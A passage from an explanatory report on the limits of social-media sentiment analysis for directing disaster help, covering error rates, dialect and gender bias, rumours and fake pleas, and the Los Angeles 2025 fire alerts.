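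Requiring a more precise location makes each post more useful but reduces coverage. If Town B's analyst accepted only posts with coordinates, and 1 percent had them, the expected number of posts would fall from 12 to about one.

### Paying for posts

Researchers did much of this work when tweets were easy to collect. Kraft and Usbeck suggested in 2022 that easy access might explain why Twitter remained the most studied platform, although it was not among the ten largest. X now charges for that access. It used to sell two flat-rate plans, at $200 and $5,000 (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). In February 2026, it moved to pay-per-use pricing and kept free access only for "for-good public utility apps" (Roboin, 2026, *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued*). That exemption may help a county that publishes alerts through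 X, but it is less clear whether it covers a county that reads residents' posts in bulk.

The new pay-per-use system could be cheaper for a small office, which can pay for a week of data during a fire and nothing for the rest of the year. But reading more posts raises both the bill and the risk of being cut off. X limits pay-per-use customers to reading 3 million posts a month, and the Maryland study's 932,325 tweets would have used nearly a third of that. Customers who need more must negotiate an enterprise contract. X also blocks requests when a customer runs out of credit or reaches its own spending limit. If posts stopped appearing halfway through a fire, an emergency manager would need to check whether X had blocked the office's requests before concluding that people in a town had stopped posting.

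Even with more money, an agency cannot collect new posts from people who have left a platform. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, compared large national election surveys from 2020 and 2024. The share of people using no social media rose by about 12 percentage points among those aged 65 and over, and by about 7 points among those under 30. Some users moved to newer platforms, but by 2025 only 8 percent of American adults used Threads and 4 percent used Bluesky. To follow these users, an agency has to search several small platforms, each with its own population and access rules.

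The mix of people who post on X has also changed. Törnberg estimates that in 2020 Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 percentage points in their share of political posts on Twitter, and that by 2024 Republicans had a modest lead. If net sentiment on X about evacuation orders differed between the 2020 and 2025 fires, the difference could reflect who was posting rather than a change in what residents thought. For the same reason, the relationship between tweets and damage that researchers found after Sandy in 2012 may not hold for X today.

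### Why reweighting cannot fill the gap

Analysts usually try to correct for this by reweighting the data. If people over 65 make up 20 percent of a town but write 5 percent of its posts, the analyst counts each of their posts four times, so that the group has its proper share of the estimate. Pollsters do something similar, and it often works.

Pollsters, though, have a better basis for correcting their samples. For Pew's 2025 survey of which platforms people use, its contractor mailed invitations to 18,800 randomly chosen households and later sent paper forms to those that had not replied. Of the 5,022 people who took part, 2,331 answered on paper. Analysts knew each address's chance of selection and corrected for it before adjusting the results to match census figures. The response rate was only 29 percent, so they had to assume that people who answered resembled those who did not, but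 nearly every adult had a chance to take part. Analysts of social posts don't know how likely anyone is to appear in their data, and people without an account or a signal cannot appear at all.

Suppose 2,000 of Town B's 10,000 affected people are over 65, but only one of the 12 posts came from someone in that group. Reweighting by age would give that post a fifth of the weight in the town's estimate, so one person's mood would represent 2,000 people. If nobody over 65 had posted, there would be no post to reweight for that group. The analyst would also have to guess each user's age, because posts rarely state it.

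Reweighting also assumes that people who post are like others of the same age, race or income who don't. That assumption is especially doubtful in a disaster. Two neighbours may both be 75, but one has power and writes that she is fine, while the other uses an oxygen machine that stopped when the electricity failed. If the analyst counts the first neighbour's post twice to make up for the second's missing post, the estimate shows less distress and becomes less accurate.

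Törnberg's surveys show how much posters can differ from other users of the same platform. In 2024, X's users still leaned slightly Democratic, although Republicans wrote more of its political posts. On both X and Facebook, the people who posted about politics most often were those with the strongest feelings for one party and against the other. Posts about a fire may come from a wider range of people than posts about politics, but matching posters to the census by age and race would not remove this kind of difference between posters and other users.

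Kraft and Usbeck propose giving extra weight to disadvantaged groups, rather than aiming for a representative sample, because those groups rely most on aid. That is a reasonable priority for an agency, but it requires posts from those groups. An agency could fill gaps with data from similar cities, but only by assuming that people there had the same experience. To find the neighbour whose oxygen machine has stopped, the agency would need a list of residents who depend on electrical equipment, or someone to knock on her door.

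## How a model scores posts, and how its errors add up

Once an analyst has 60 posts from Town A and 12 from Town B, a model labels them. A typical classifier converts a post into numbers and gives each possible label a score, with the scores adding up to 1. For "Road out is blocked, what do we do", it might give neutral 0.45, negative 0.40 and positive 0.15. The program keeps only the top label and counts the post as neutral, so the count doesn't show that negative scored almost as high. A large language model usually writes only the label, which also hides near ties.

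Whether a post counts as negative depends on the labelling instructions. In *Beyond What Is Visible*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) told language models to label a disaster tweet negative if it conveyed fear, loss, danger or complaint, even alongside facts, and to choose neutral when unsure. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026) had people label some 200,000 Bangla comments on Bangladesh's 2024 uprising and the floods that followed, and told them to mark mixed comments neutral. "Power's back but the school is gone" would probably be negative under the first set of instructions and neutral under the second. If a county switched to software with different instructions during a fire, its estimates could change even if people's feelings stayed the same.

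### Typical mistakes

Some kinds of post cause trouble repeatedly. In these invented examples, the last column gives a label that a model might plausibly choose.

| Post | What a reader would understand | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| "Great, another evacuation map that won't load. Love it." | Anger, from someone without a map | Positive |
| "Lord, watch over everyone on Ridge Road tonight" | Hope and solidarity | Negative |
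| "Thank God for our neighbors. Still no insulin." | Gratitude, and an urgent need | Positive |
| "Two adults, one baby, 14 Elm Street. Water at the stairs." | A plea for help | Neutral |
| "The governor let this town burn. Vote him out." | Anger at a politician | Negative |
| "Crying in Ohio for everyone who lost a home in Town B" | Sorrow from far away | Negative |

The labels for the governor and Ohio posts are correct, and a more accurate model would choose them too. The mistake comes later, if the analyst counts those posts as evidence of how people in Town B are coping.

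Alim and colleagues found real examples of the other problems. Someone commented "Ah, what a matter of pride!" under a news post about a prime minister's former servant who had become enormously rich. A language model without training on the dataset labelled the comment positive. The same model labelled a prayer for everyone's protection negative, apparently because the news post above it reported flood deaths. It also labelled "This is Hasina's doing", a comment blaming the prime minister for an internet slowdown, as neutral. After training on hand-labelled comments from the dataset, the model labelled all three correctly.

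Sarcasm is hard to detect because the words are often cheerful. *Commander-GPT* (2025) describes language models that took a tweet about a busy visitor centre literally, and others that relied on hashtags to recognise a joke. When Alim and colleagues gave four smaller models the original post as context for the comment, accuracy rose by 7 to 11 percentage points. An agency that searches by keyword and collects only the matching replies will lose that context.

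### Two equal towns, two different figures

Two error rates determine how far individual mistakes distort a town's figure. Sensitivity is the share of truly negative posts that the model labels negative. The false positive rate is the share of other posts, neutral or positive, that it wrongly labels negative. If p is the true share of negative posts, the model will on average report a share q:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

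Suppose 60 percent of the posts in both towns are truly negative, and the false positive rate is 10 percent in both. The model's sensitivity is 85 percent in Town A but only 60 percent in Town B, perhaps because more people in Town B write pleas for help in unemotional language or use a dialect that the model classifies less accurately.

Town A: 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.55

Town B: 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.40

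An emergency manager would see an estimate of 55 percent negative posts in one town and 40 percent in Town B, although the true shares are equal. If the manager sent help to the town with the higher estimate, Town B would miss that help because the model misclassified its posts.

Comparing each town with its own past only partly avoids this problem. The change in the reported share equals the change in the true share multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate. If the true share of negative posts rose by 20 percentage points in both towns, the reported share would rise by 15 points in Town A and 10 in Town B. On a calm day, the model can also overstate the share. If only 5 percent of Town A's posts were truly negative, the model would report about 14 percent, and most of the posts it counted as negative would be false positives.

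### Correcting the figure

An analyst who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

p = (q − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For Town A, this gives (0.55 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10), or 0.60. For Town B, it gives (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10), also 0.60. Net sentiment is harder to correct because it also depends on errors in the positive labels, so the analyst needs to know how often the model confuses each label with each of the others.

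The correction works only with the right error rates. Using Town A's sensitivity for Town B would give 0.30 ÷ 0.75, or 0.40, which is no correction at all. A model's published accuracy can't replace the right error rates either. *MASH* (2025), which presents hurricane posts from three platforms, prompts a model for sentiment using a method that earlier research had tested on 26 datasets. That is a sensible way to choose a method, but an average over 26 datasets doesn't give the sensitivity for one town in one hurricane.

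To find it, people have to label a random sample of local posts from the current event and compare their labels with the model's. The sample must be fairly large. If they found 100 truly negative posts in Town B and the model had caught 60 of them, the margin of error on its sensitivity would be about 10 points either way. The corrected share could then be anywhere from 50 to 75 percent, even if the analyst knew the other figures exactly. Finding those 100 posts would mean reading about 170. Town B has only 12 posts, so someone might as well read them all instead of using the model.

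Collecting more posts doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces only random error, the variation that comes from which posts happen to be sampled. When the true share is 60 percent but the reported share is 40, the usual 95 percent margin runs very roughly from 12 to 68 percent with 12 posts, from 37 to 43 percent with 1,200, and from 39 to 41 percent with 12,000. Low sensitivity is a systematic error that pushes the estimate in the same direction in every sample, so more data only makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

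### Language, dialect and gender

Sensitivity could easily differ between two real towns. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) compared how language models and people judged the urgency of the same crisis scenarios in different languages. People's ratings stayed consistent, but the models' ratings varied a good deal with the language. The study measured urgency rather than sentiment, but a county that sorted posts by either could make the same kind of mistake. Translating everything into English first may not help, because the study also found that translation quality fell sharply for languages with little digital text.

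English posts can be harder to classify when they come from countries where English is not the native language. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs* (Imran, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well six language models classified 15,160 tweets from 19 disasters by the kind of information they contained. Every model did better on tweets from countries where English is the native language. The tweets came from an English-language collection, so the gap isn't just a failure to read foreign languages. But the two groups of countries also had different disasters, which may explain some of the gap.

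Recent tests of dialect have mostly used other kinds of text. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) measured which adjectives ten language models associated with writers of different kinds of English. Nine models showed stronger negative associations for African American Vernacular English when the writer was a prospective neighbour, and all ten did when the writer was a roommate. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models favoured standard English continuations even for text written in African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training. The reward models matched human preferences about 4 percent less often on African American Language texts than on mainstream English ones.

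None of these dialect studies measured sentiment in disaster posts, so they can't supply error rates for a real town. They also don't show whether a model would make a community look calmer or more distressed than it is. The community would look calmer if the model missed distress expressed in a dialect (low sensitivity), and more distressed if the model labeled ordinary remarks as hostile (a high false positive rate). If the false positive rate in Town A were 30 percent instead of 10, the model would label 63 percent of posts negative instead of 55.

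The evidence on gender is larger and more direct. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people tag their own posts with a mood. Word lists, trained classifiers and language models all made more errors on men's posts than on women's. The researchers also worked out how large a false difference this could create between two groups who express a feeling equally often:

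false difference = (1 − e) ÷ (1 − (e + Δ)) − 1

Here e is the share of women's posts that the model gets wrong, and Δ is the additional share for men. If a model misses 20 percent of women's fearful posts and 28 percent of men's, an all-female group will appear 11 percent more fearful than an equally frightened all-male group. The false difference exceeded 10 percent in nearly half of the combinations of model and mood that Smirnov and colleagues tested, and reached 50 percent in some.

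TalkLife is not a disaster platform, and the posts date from 2011 to 2019. Still, the mix of people posting can change quickly in a disaster. If more women than men left a town early, the model's estimate of fear among those who remained might fall, partly because the model is less accurate on men's posts.

Concern about such bias predates today's language models. In 2018, researchers audited some 200 sentiment systems using the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of template sentences that differ only in words indicating a person's race or gender. In 2022, Kraft and Usbeck warned that biased sentiment tools were already in use for crisis analysis, and that hate-speech detectors could overestimate the toxicity of African American Vernacular English. They recommended reporting accuracy separately for each group. An emergency agency following this advice would report separate error rates for each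 language and neighbourhood, with enough labelled posts to estimate each rate.

### When the next disaster is different

A model trained on past disasters can learn patterns that don't apply to new ones. If many posts tagged #JakartaFlood report damaged buildings, the model may learn to treat the hashtag as a sign of damage, which won't help it classify posts about a fire in California. Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* by training models on earlier disasters and evaluating them on later ones. The models classified tweets by the kind of information they contained. The researchers scored them using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of relevant cases it finds.

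A standard BERT model scored 0.69 on one collection of tweets, and 0.52 and 0.50 on two others. The researchers then reduced the influence of names, hashtags and numbers and allowed for differences between types of disaster, which raised the scores to 0.71, 0.56 and 0.54. The improved model still made many mistakes.

Alim and colleagues ran a similar test on sentiment. When the training and test comments came from the whole period of the uprising and floods, their best small model was 75 percent accurate. They then trained it only on comments up to 5 August 2024 and tested it on the last eleven days of the month, when the floods dominated discussion. Its accuracy fell to 55 percent. Across four models and two later periods, F1 scores fell by 0.19 to 0.28. The smaller training set may explain part of that loss, and the change from a political uprising to a flood was unusually sharp. But topics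 also change during a wildfire. People write about smoke and escape routes on the first day, and about insurance and blame a week later. Hand-labelled posts from the first day may therefore give the wrong correction for the second week.

Accuracy also varies between disasters for reasons that are hard to foresee. In *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026), models did relatively badly on the 2018 Kerala floods, where more than half of the training tweets were about rescue, volunteering or donations. The researchers suspect that the models had too few examples of other kinds of tweets. Imran and colleagues also found that OpenAI's models did worst on floods. A county that buys software based on its average score cannot tell whether it will do badly in the next flood.

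### People disagree about the right label

The correction formula treats human labels as the truth, but people often disagree. In the Bangla study, two trained native speakers who knew the events labeled each comment. Their agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Given the mix of labels in the dataset, that implies the pairs chose the same label about 83 percent of the time. For the rest, roughly one comment in six, a senior colleague decided between two reasonable readings.

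Shaeri and colleagues note that labellers are often inconsistent when a post is politically charged or emotionally subtle, as many posts about disasters are. A model can also be marked wrong for a sensible answer because the human label is questionable. *BARRAC* (2026), a study of Arabic dialects, attributes some of its model's apparent mistakes on sentiment and sarcasm to such labels.

Readers can also misjudge what the writer felt. Smirnov and colleagues examined an experiment in which people described an event that had caused them a particular emotion, and five readers guessed the emotion after the word for it was removed. Readers were wrong about 28 percent of the time for men and 24 percent for women. If local labellers miss the same distress that the model misses, the model's sensitivity will look better than it is, and the correction formula will leave that part of the error in place.

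### Accurate on average, wrong on the urgent posts

High overall accuracy can hide failure on the posts that matter most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts are urgent requests for help. A model that labels every post "not urgent" would be 98 percent accurate but miss all 20. Real models show a milder form of the same problem. The final classifier in *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (2026) correctly classified 83 percent of 17,356 test posts but did poorly on several of the 11 categories, including posts about response efforts.

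*Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (Molek, Venable and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models small enough to run on a laptop without an internet connection. Each model labelled 77,484 disaster tweets using the instructions that the original human labellers had used. Qwen3, the best model overall, had an F1 score of 0.89 for tweets about injured or dead people but only 0.39 for tweets about urgent needs. Gemma 2 found 82 percent of the tweets about urgent needs, but only 9 percent of the tweets it put in that category belonged there, so a dispatcher would have to open about 11 tweets to find each real one.

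Imran and colleagues found the same weakness in larger models. GPT-4o mislabelled 24 percent of tweets about urgent needs as rescue, volunteering or donation efforts, because it confused calls for help with reports of help under way.

Molek and colleagues then tested a more useful way to sort tweets that people had already labelled as urgent needs, by checking which of six details each one stated, including the location, the number of people and how to reach them. Only 18 of the 1,651 tweets stated four of the details, and none stated more. Gemma 3 flagged 97 tweets, which a dispatcher could read quickly, and these included 16 of the 18. The reference answers came from GPT-4o, which had agreed with one of the researchers on 356 of 360 judgements.

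This test started from human labels, so it excluded errors from the earlier step. In a real system, the errors from both steps would compound. If a model found 60 percent of the urgent posts and the next step kept 89 percent of those, a dispatcher would see only 53 percent of all urgent posts.

### What better models change

Newer models have made it easier to adapt software to a disaster. *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* (2026) adjusted only about 2 percent of a language model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, and reached 80 percent accuracy on ten kinds of humanitarian information. In the Bangla study, a small retrained model was 78 percent accurate on sentiment, compared with 76 percent for the best model given only instructions and examples. *GENDIS* (2026) found that trained classifiers matched or beat language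 models not trained for the task at judging attitudes in YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, although accuracy varied across countries and languages.

A larger or more expensive model is not always better. Ma and colleagues compared eight models' labels for disaster tweets with human labels. Mistral-8B, a small open model, was 75 percent accurate, while GPT-5 Thinking was 55 percent accurate. This result needs some caution because all five commercial models' accuracies were exact multiples of 5 percent, which may mean the researchers tested them on far fewer tweets. Stronger models have also appeared since. But the choice of model can affect a whole city's estimate. It changed Pasadena's score during the January 2025 fires from negative to positive.

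With a perfect model, one with 100 percent sensitivity and no false positives, an agency would correctly find that 60 percent of posts were negative in both towns. But Town B's figure would still be based on 12 posts, one of which might be from Ohio. The post about the missing insulin could also count as positive because its writer was thankful.

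## Rumours, political anger and manufactured posts

The sad post from Ohio is one of several kinds that can distort Town B's figure even when the model labels them correctly. A resident may be furious because she believes a rumour, or a campaigner may name the town to attack the governor. Other posts come from accounts with no real person behind them. Each of these posts, if negative, would lower the town's net sentiment as much as one from someone trapped there.

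### Anger at politicians during California's fires

Political anger is the best measured of these problems, thanks to Chen, Hagen and colleagues' *Politicized Attention Shifts Amplify Polarization in the Information Ecosystem during California Wildfires* (2026). They collected 1,349,990 X posts from January 2016 to 12 February 2025 that contained terms such as "wildfire" and that Brandwatch, a commercial monitoring service, had classified as coming from California. A language model identified the public bodies, officials, charities and news outlets mentioned in each post, and labelled the poster's stance towards each one as negative, neutral or positive. Stance is narrower than sentiment. "We lost the house, but the firefighters were heroes" expresses grief, but its stance towards the firefighters is positive.

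X users were more critical of politicians than of agencies. The researchers calculated a sentiment score by subtracting negative mentions from positive ones and dividing by all mentions, including neutral ones. During severe fires, the average score for individual officials fell from 0.12 to 0.02, while the average for government organisations fell only from 0.19 to 0.16.

The tone did not follow the size of the fires either. The average county score was 0.14 in 2020, when large fires burned 4.14 million acres, and −0.19 in the first six weeks of 2025. Acreage is a poor measure of harm, and the 2025 fires destroyed whole neighbourhoods, so part of the difference may reflect real losses, but the score alone cannot show how much.

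To find out which anger was most visible, the team examined reposts that mentioned government agencies. At the peak around the Los Angeles fires, the negative share was 39 percent if every user counted equally. It rose to 50 percent when the researchers weighted posts by views, and to 80 percent when they weighted them by engagement, meaning likes, reposts and replies:

engagement-weighted negative share = engagement with negative posts ÷ engagement with all posts

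A dashboard that put the most popular posts first would have made these users look about twice as hostile to government as they were on average.

Attention also moved towards politicians. Chen and colleagues found that, among the 1 percent of accounts that other users reposted most, journalists drew about 90 percent of the engagement with negative posts during the fires of August and September 2020, while politicians drew about 57 percent in January 2025. The most reposted message came from an eyewitness in the 2020 period and from Bill Essayli, then a Republican state legislator, in 2025. Across the series, 25 of 44 surges in negative engagement centred on political conflict.

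To measure polarisation, the researchers mapped who replied to or reposted whom each year, and an algorithm sorted the users into communities. They then calculated:

E–I index = (ties between communities − ties within communities) ÷ all ties

The index fell from about −0.15 in 2022 to −0.45 in 2024, meaning the share of interactions between communities fell from roughly 43 to 28 percent. Each network covered only the 2,000 most connected users, and the mix of people on X changed during those years, so the drop may not mean that the same people stopped talking to each other. The study is also observational, so despite its title, it can't establish that shifts of attention caused the polarisation.

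### What a political fight does to a town's figure

Town B's 12 posts include 8 negative and 4 positive ones, giving a net sentiment of −0.33. Suppose a politician blames the governor for the fire there, and 40 people elsewhere in the state write angry posts naming the town. If the analyst counts them, net sentiment falls to (4 − 48) ÷ 52, or −0.85, although nothing has changed for the residents. Forty posts praising the town's firefighters would instead raise the score to +0.69.

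The extra posts can also hide a real change. If conditions worsened and all 12 local posts turned negative, the figure would fall only from −0.85 to −1, compared with a fall from −0.33 to −1 without the outsiders' posts.

Political posts probably push estimates down more often than up. *The Firestorm Within the Firestorm*, a Wake Forest University thesis, used a word list to score nearly 1,300 tweets about the 2025 California fires, then closely examined the 25 most negative and the 25 most positive. Most of the positive tweets lacked the political commentary found in the negative ones. Fifty tweets is a small sample, but the pattern fits what Chen and colleagues found in a much larger one.

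### Rumours and fabricated images

After the 2023 Maui fires killed more than 100 people, thousands of social media users claimed that the government had started them with an energy weapon. In *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*, Bittle (2026) traces the fires to a broken power pole and describes a second rumour, that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid. FEMA also saw accounts linked to China spreading a story about a "weather weapon".

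A resident who believed the rumour about homes might post in real fear, and a model that labelled the post negative would be correct. The county could use that post to find the rumour and answer it, but would be wrong to treat her fear as a sign that her street needed more fire engines.

Similar stories followed Hurricane Helene, which flooded western North Carolina in September 2024. One claimed that officials planned to seize the town of Chimney Rock and bulldoze bodies under the rubble. More than 2.5 million people read one X post making the seizure claim, according to PolitiFact, and the county called it "entirely false". Another rumour was that 20 people had died in a trailer park in Black Mountain and that the authorities were hiding it. Joselow, Oremus and De Vynck quote a resident of the park in *Helene response hampered by misinformation, conspiracy theories* who knew of no deaths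 there and could "barely get service". He could hardly post about his own neighbourhood while people with a working connection were discussing it.

AI has made it easier to add pictures and video to false posts. During the Helene response, the North Carolina Department of Public Safety's *Ground Truth* warned that circulating AI-generated images did not show real conditions. Jiji Press' *Aomori Quake Disinformation Spreads on Social Media* (2025) reported that fake videos, probably AI-generated, spread after an earthquake off Aomori in December 2025. In August 2026, misinformation researchers warned that profiteers and foreign operatives were exploiting wildfires in British Columbia (Daflos, *B.C. wildfires being exploited by bad actors, Russian operatives, profiteers*, 2026). A month later, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described a wave of AI-made videos announcing severe weather that no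 forecaster had predicted.

False posts can spread widely without AI. Jiji Press' *Expert Warns of Disinformation over Kumamoto Earthquake* (2026) describes an X post that claimed an earthquake was man-made. The post drew more than two million views in two days.

### When false posts moved responders

Most of these cases show only that falsehoods spread. In a few, they demonstrably changed what responders did.

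After the earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024, a government research institute scanned a tenth of Japanese posts on X and found 1,091 pleas for rescue in the first 24 hours. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024) reports that the institute judged 104 of them false, compared with one of 573 pleas after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake. The institute looked for signs of false pleas, such as addresses that don't exist, and acknowledges that its estimates may be wrong.

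The ministry later interviewed local governments and other organisations in the area. Its *Survey Results on Digital Utilization Trends in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* (2025) reports that rescue teams responded to false posts and found nobody who needed help. The published summary does not give the number of these trips. *Disaster and Disinformation* describes one case in which police sent a crew in response to a false post about a family trapped under a collapsed building.

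Joselow and colleagues report that during Helene, a false story about a dam about to burst made hundreds of people evacuate and diverted first responders' attention. Federal responders also left Rutherford County on a Saturday in October after a reported militia threat, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) linked to weeks of misinformation about FEMA. The agency suspended door-to-door visits in North Carolina, then resumed them on the Monday. Los Angeles Times' *FEMA resumes door-to-door visits in North Carolina after threats tied to disinformation* (2024) reports that a sheriff's office had arrested one man and concluded that he acted alone.

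Answering rumours also takes staff time. The New Zealand Herald reported that Rutherford County's sheriff spent days refuting them. The county had few people to spare. In *After the Flood Came the Lies*, Long (2026) describes how its emergency manager had to ask the public transit director to answer phones and handle the media.

In December 2025, after a small earthquake in northwest England, a suspected AI-generated image appeared to show heavy damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail closed the line for about an hour and a half to inspect the bridge, delaying 32 services (1News, 2025). In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), a transport minister defended the decision, explaining that the company treated the image like any other unconfirmed report. The closure was reasonable, since ignoring the image could have killed people if the damage had been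 real.

Responders in these cases acted on a supposed fact or a threat, not on a sentiment estimate. So the cases show how false posts can waste help, but not how often a false estimate would do so.

### What officials feared

It is much less certain that rumours kept people from asking for aid. *As Trump pushes false FEMA claims, officials warn of 'extremely damaging' impacts* (Barr, 2024) reports that Keith Turi, a senior FEMA official, said conspiracy theories about Helene were "stopping people from registering for assistance". FEMA's administrator, Deanne Criswell, was more cautious, expressing concern in News From The States that the lies might discourage applications. Both spoke within two weeks of the storm. Testing the claim would require comparing applications from similarly damaged places where the rumours had and had not spread.

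*Hurricane Helene After Action Review*, North Carolina's official review by Sutton and Arzamarski, supports a broader version of the concern. Many of the emergency workers who took part called disinformation a central challenge. Their accounts are good evidence that it made their work harder, but they don't show how many residents went without aid.

However, local officials told NOTUS (2024) that the lies had not fully reached the people they were helping, most of whom had no access to social media for the first few days. One public information officer added that mistrust "almost always falls away when it's human-to-human". In-person contact may now be harder to provide, because GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that FEMA has ended its door-to-door canvassing.

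Harm to other victims in Noto is likewise feared but unproven. Ryall described false pleas as "potentially diverting help". The risk is real because a crew sent to an empty house cannot help people elsewhere, but nobody has publicly identified a person who died or waited longer because of a false plea.

### If posting brings help

Once people know that posts affect where help goes, they have a reason to post more. Residents could agree to post frightened messages every hour. A mayor could ask staff to do the same, or to post thanks and reassurance if the mayor wanted to appear in control. Neighbouring towns would then have to post more too or receive less help.

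A few dishonest people could most easily manipulate the sentiment scores of towns with few posts, and those towns would have the most to gain or lose. Ten extra negative posts would move Town B from −0.33 to −0.64, but would move Town A, which has 60 posts, only to −0.43.

There is no well-documented case of residents or officials posting on social media to draw crews or supplies to their own area. This is only weak evidence that they wouldn't, because no agency is publicly known to allocate resources by sentiment, so people have had little reason to try.

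People have faked pleas for other rewards. The Japan Times (2024) reported the arrest of a 25-year-old from Saitama, near Tokyo, who admitted posing as a Noto earthquake victim because he wanted a lot of responses. Many other accounts copied rescue pleas, apparently to increase their views, which can earn money. The Japanese white paper cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the users who posted duplicates did not normally use Japanese.

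People with real emergencies also adapt how they post. When residents of Noto could not reach fire stations by phone, they posted pleas with hashtags such as "SOS" and "Please Share", and strangers phoned the stations for them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Artificial Earthquake Caused by the US*. This was a sensible response, but it means that neither urgency nor repetition can separate honest pleas from false ones.

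### What filters remove

Counting only local accounts is an incomplete defence. It would exclude the sympathetic post from Ohio and, if his profile gave his real location, the man in Saitama. But it would exclude evacuees, relatives asking for help on someone's behalf, and residents whose profiles give no location. Residents can spread rumours too, as they did with the false story about the North Carolina dam. The area counted as local also has to be small. Chen and colleagues kept only posts from California, and these still contained plenty of political conflict.

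Removing duplicates is safer if the agency keeps one copy of every plea. Chen and colleagues deleted posts with exactly the same text, which stops a copied message from being counted many times. But changing one word defeats an exact match, and a language model can write a thousand different versions. Looser matching would catch more of these, but might also merge "trapped at 14 Elm Street" with "trapped at 16 Elm Street".

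Bot filters do the most harm to real residents. Chen and colleagues used a list of known bot accounts, a cautious method that misses new bots. A stricter filter might flag recently created accounts with few followers and sudden bursts of activity. That would include a 70-year-old who opens an account because the phones are down, or someone who last posted three years ago.

Suppose 1,000 accounts post pleas and 100 of them are fake, close to the share in Noto. A filter that catches 80 percent of the fakes and wrongly removes 10 percent of the real accounts would remove 80 fake accounts and 90 real ones. The fake share would drop from 10 percent to about 2, but more than half of the accounts removed would belong to people asking for help. If most of those people were older, the filter would also widen the coverage gap.

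An agency can accept some of that loss when it estimates the mood of a city, provided it checks who is missing from the data. It shouldn't apply the same filter to pleas for rescue. It's better to send doubtful pleas to a person, with a note explaining the doubt.

Checking posts against other sources excludes fewer people, but a contradiction is a poor reason to delete a plea for help. In the Noto data, the system found conflicting reports for 254 pleas, while the institute judged only 104 pleas false, so deleting every contradicted plea would have removed at least 150 that the institute had not judged false.

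The other sources can also be wrong. WBIR reported that during Helene, officials in Cocke County, Tennessee, acted on official reports when they issued urgent warnings of a dam failure, but the dam had not failed. *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hoaxers now use AI-generated voices and sound effects to make convincing emergency calls. A false post and a false call could therefore appear to confirm each other, especially if the same person made both.

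Checks take time as well. The railway could close a line for 90 minutes while inspectors looked at a bridge, but a family in a flooding house may not be able to wait that long. A quick reply asking which floor they are on would sometimes help confirm that a plea is real, although someone whose phone has died could not answer. FEMA's 2016 rules generally barred its watch staff from interacting with users, so local responders would have had to ask.

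## The January 2025 Los Angeles fires as a test

Even without rumours and fake accounts, a sentiment estimate is useful for deciding where to send help only if it shows where people are in danger. The January 2025 fires in Los Angeles County can be used to test this because investigators have established when officials warned many of the areas and where people died, and researchers have calculated sentiment estimates for some of the same places.

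The fires killed 31 people and destroyed 16,251 properties, according to *LA County Releases After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies*. The Palisades fire started at about 10:30 a.m. on 7 January in the coastal hills of Los Angeles and spread towards Malibu. The Eaton fire started at about 6:15 that evening in a canyon above Altadena, a community next to Pasadena that has no city government and relies on the county's firefighters and sheriff.

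### When officials warned each area

Lake Avenue divides Altadena into east and west. The times below come from Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), a consultants' review for Los Angeles County, and from the county's published summary of an earlier review by another firm, McChrystal Group.

| Time | Event in the Eaton fire |
|---|---|
| 6:48 p.m. | Advisory to 12 zones, including Altadena east of Lake Avenue |
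| 7:26 p.m. | First evacuation orders, for five Altadena zones east of Lake Avenue, Kinneloa Mesa and one Pasadena zone |
| 9:00 p.m. | Orders for two more Altadena zones just east of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | First confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | Radio report that the fire is moving west |
| 3:25 a.m. | First orders for 13 Altadena zones west of Lake Avenue |
| About 5:13 a.m. | Main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

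The first evacuation orders east of Lake Avenue came 71 minutes after the fire started, while residents to the west waited another eight hours. All but one of the 19 people killed lived in west Altadena, and the victims' average age was 77, according to KFI AM 640's *AG Opens Civil Rights Probe into Eaton Fire Response in West Altadena* (2026). The Facebook mobility study described earlier used an older toll of 17.

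In December 2026, the state auditor reported late and missing Wireless Emergency Alerts, which sound an alarm on every phone in a chosen area. MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reports that one Eaton zone never received an alert about its evacuation order. Nine groups of zones received theirs only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived, and all 19 of the Eaton fire's deaths occurred in those groups. In the Palisades fire, three zones received no alert and five received one only when the fire was within half a mile. Seven of that fire's 12 deaths occurred in those eight zones.

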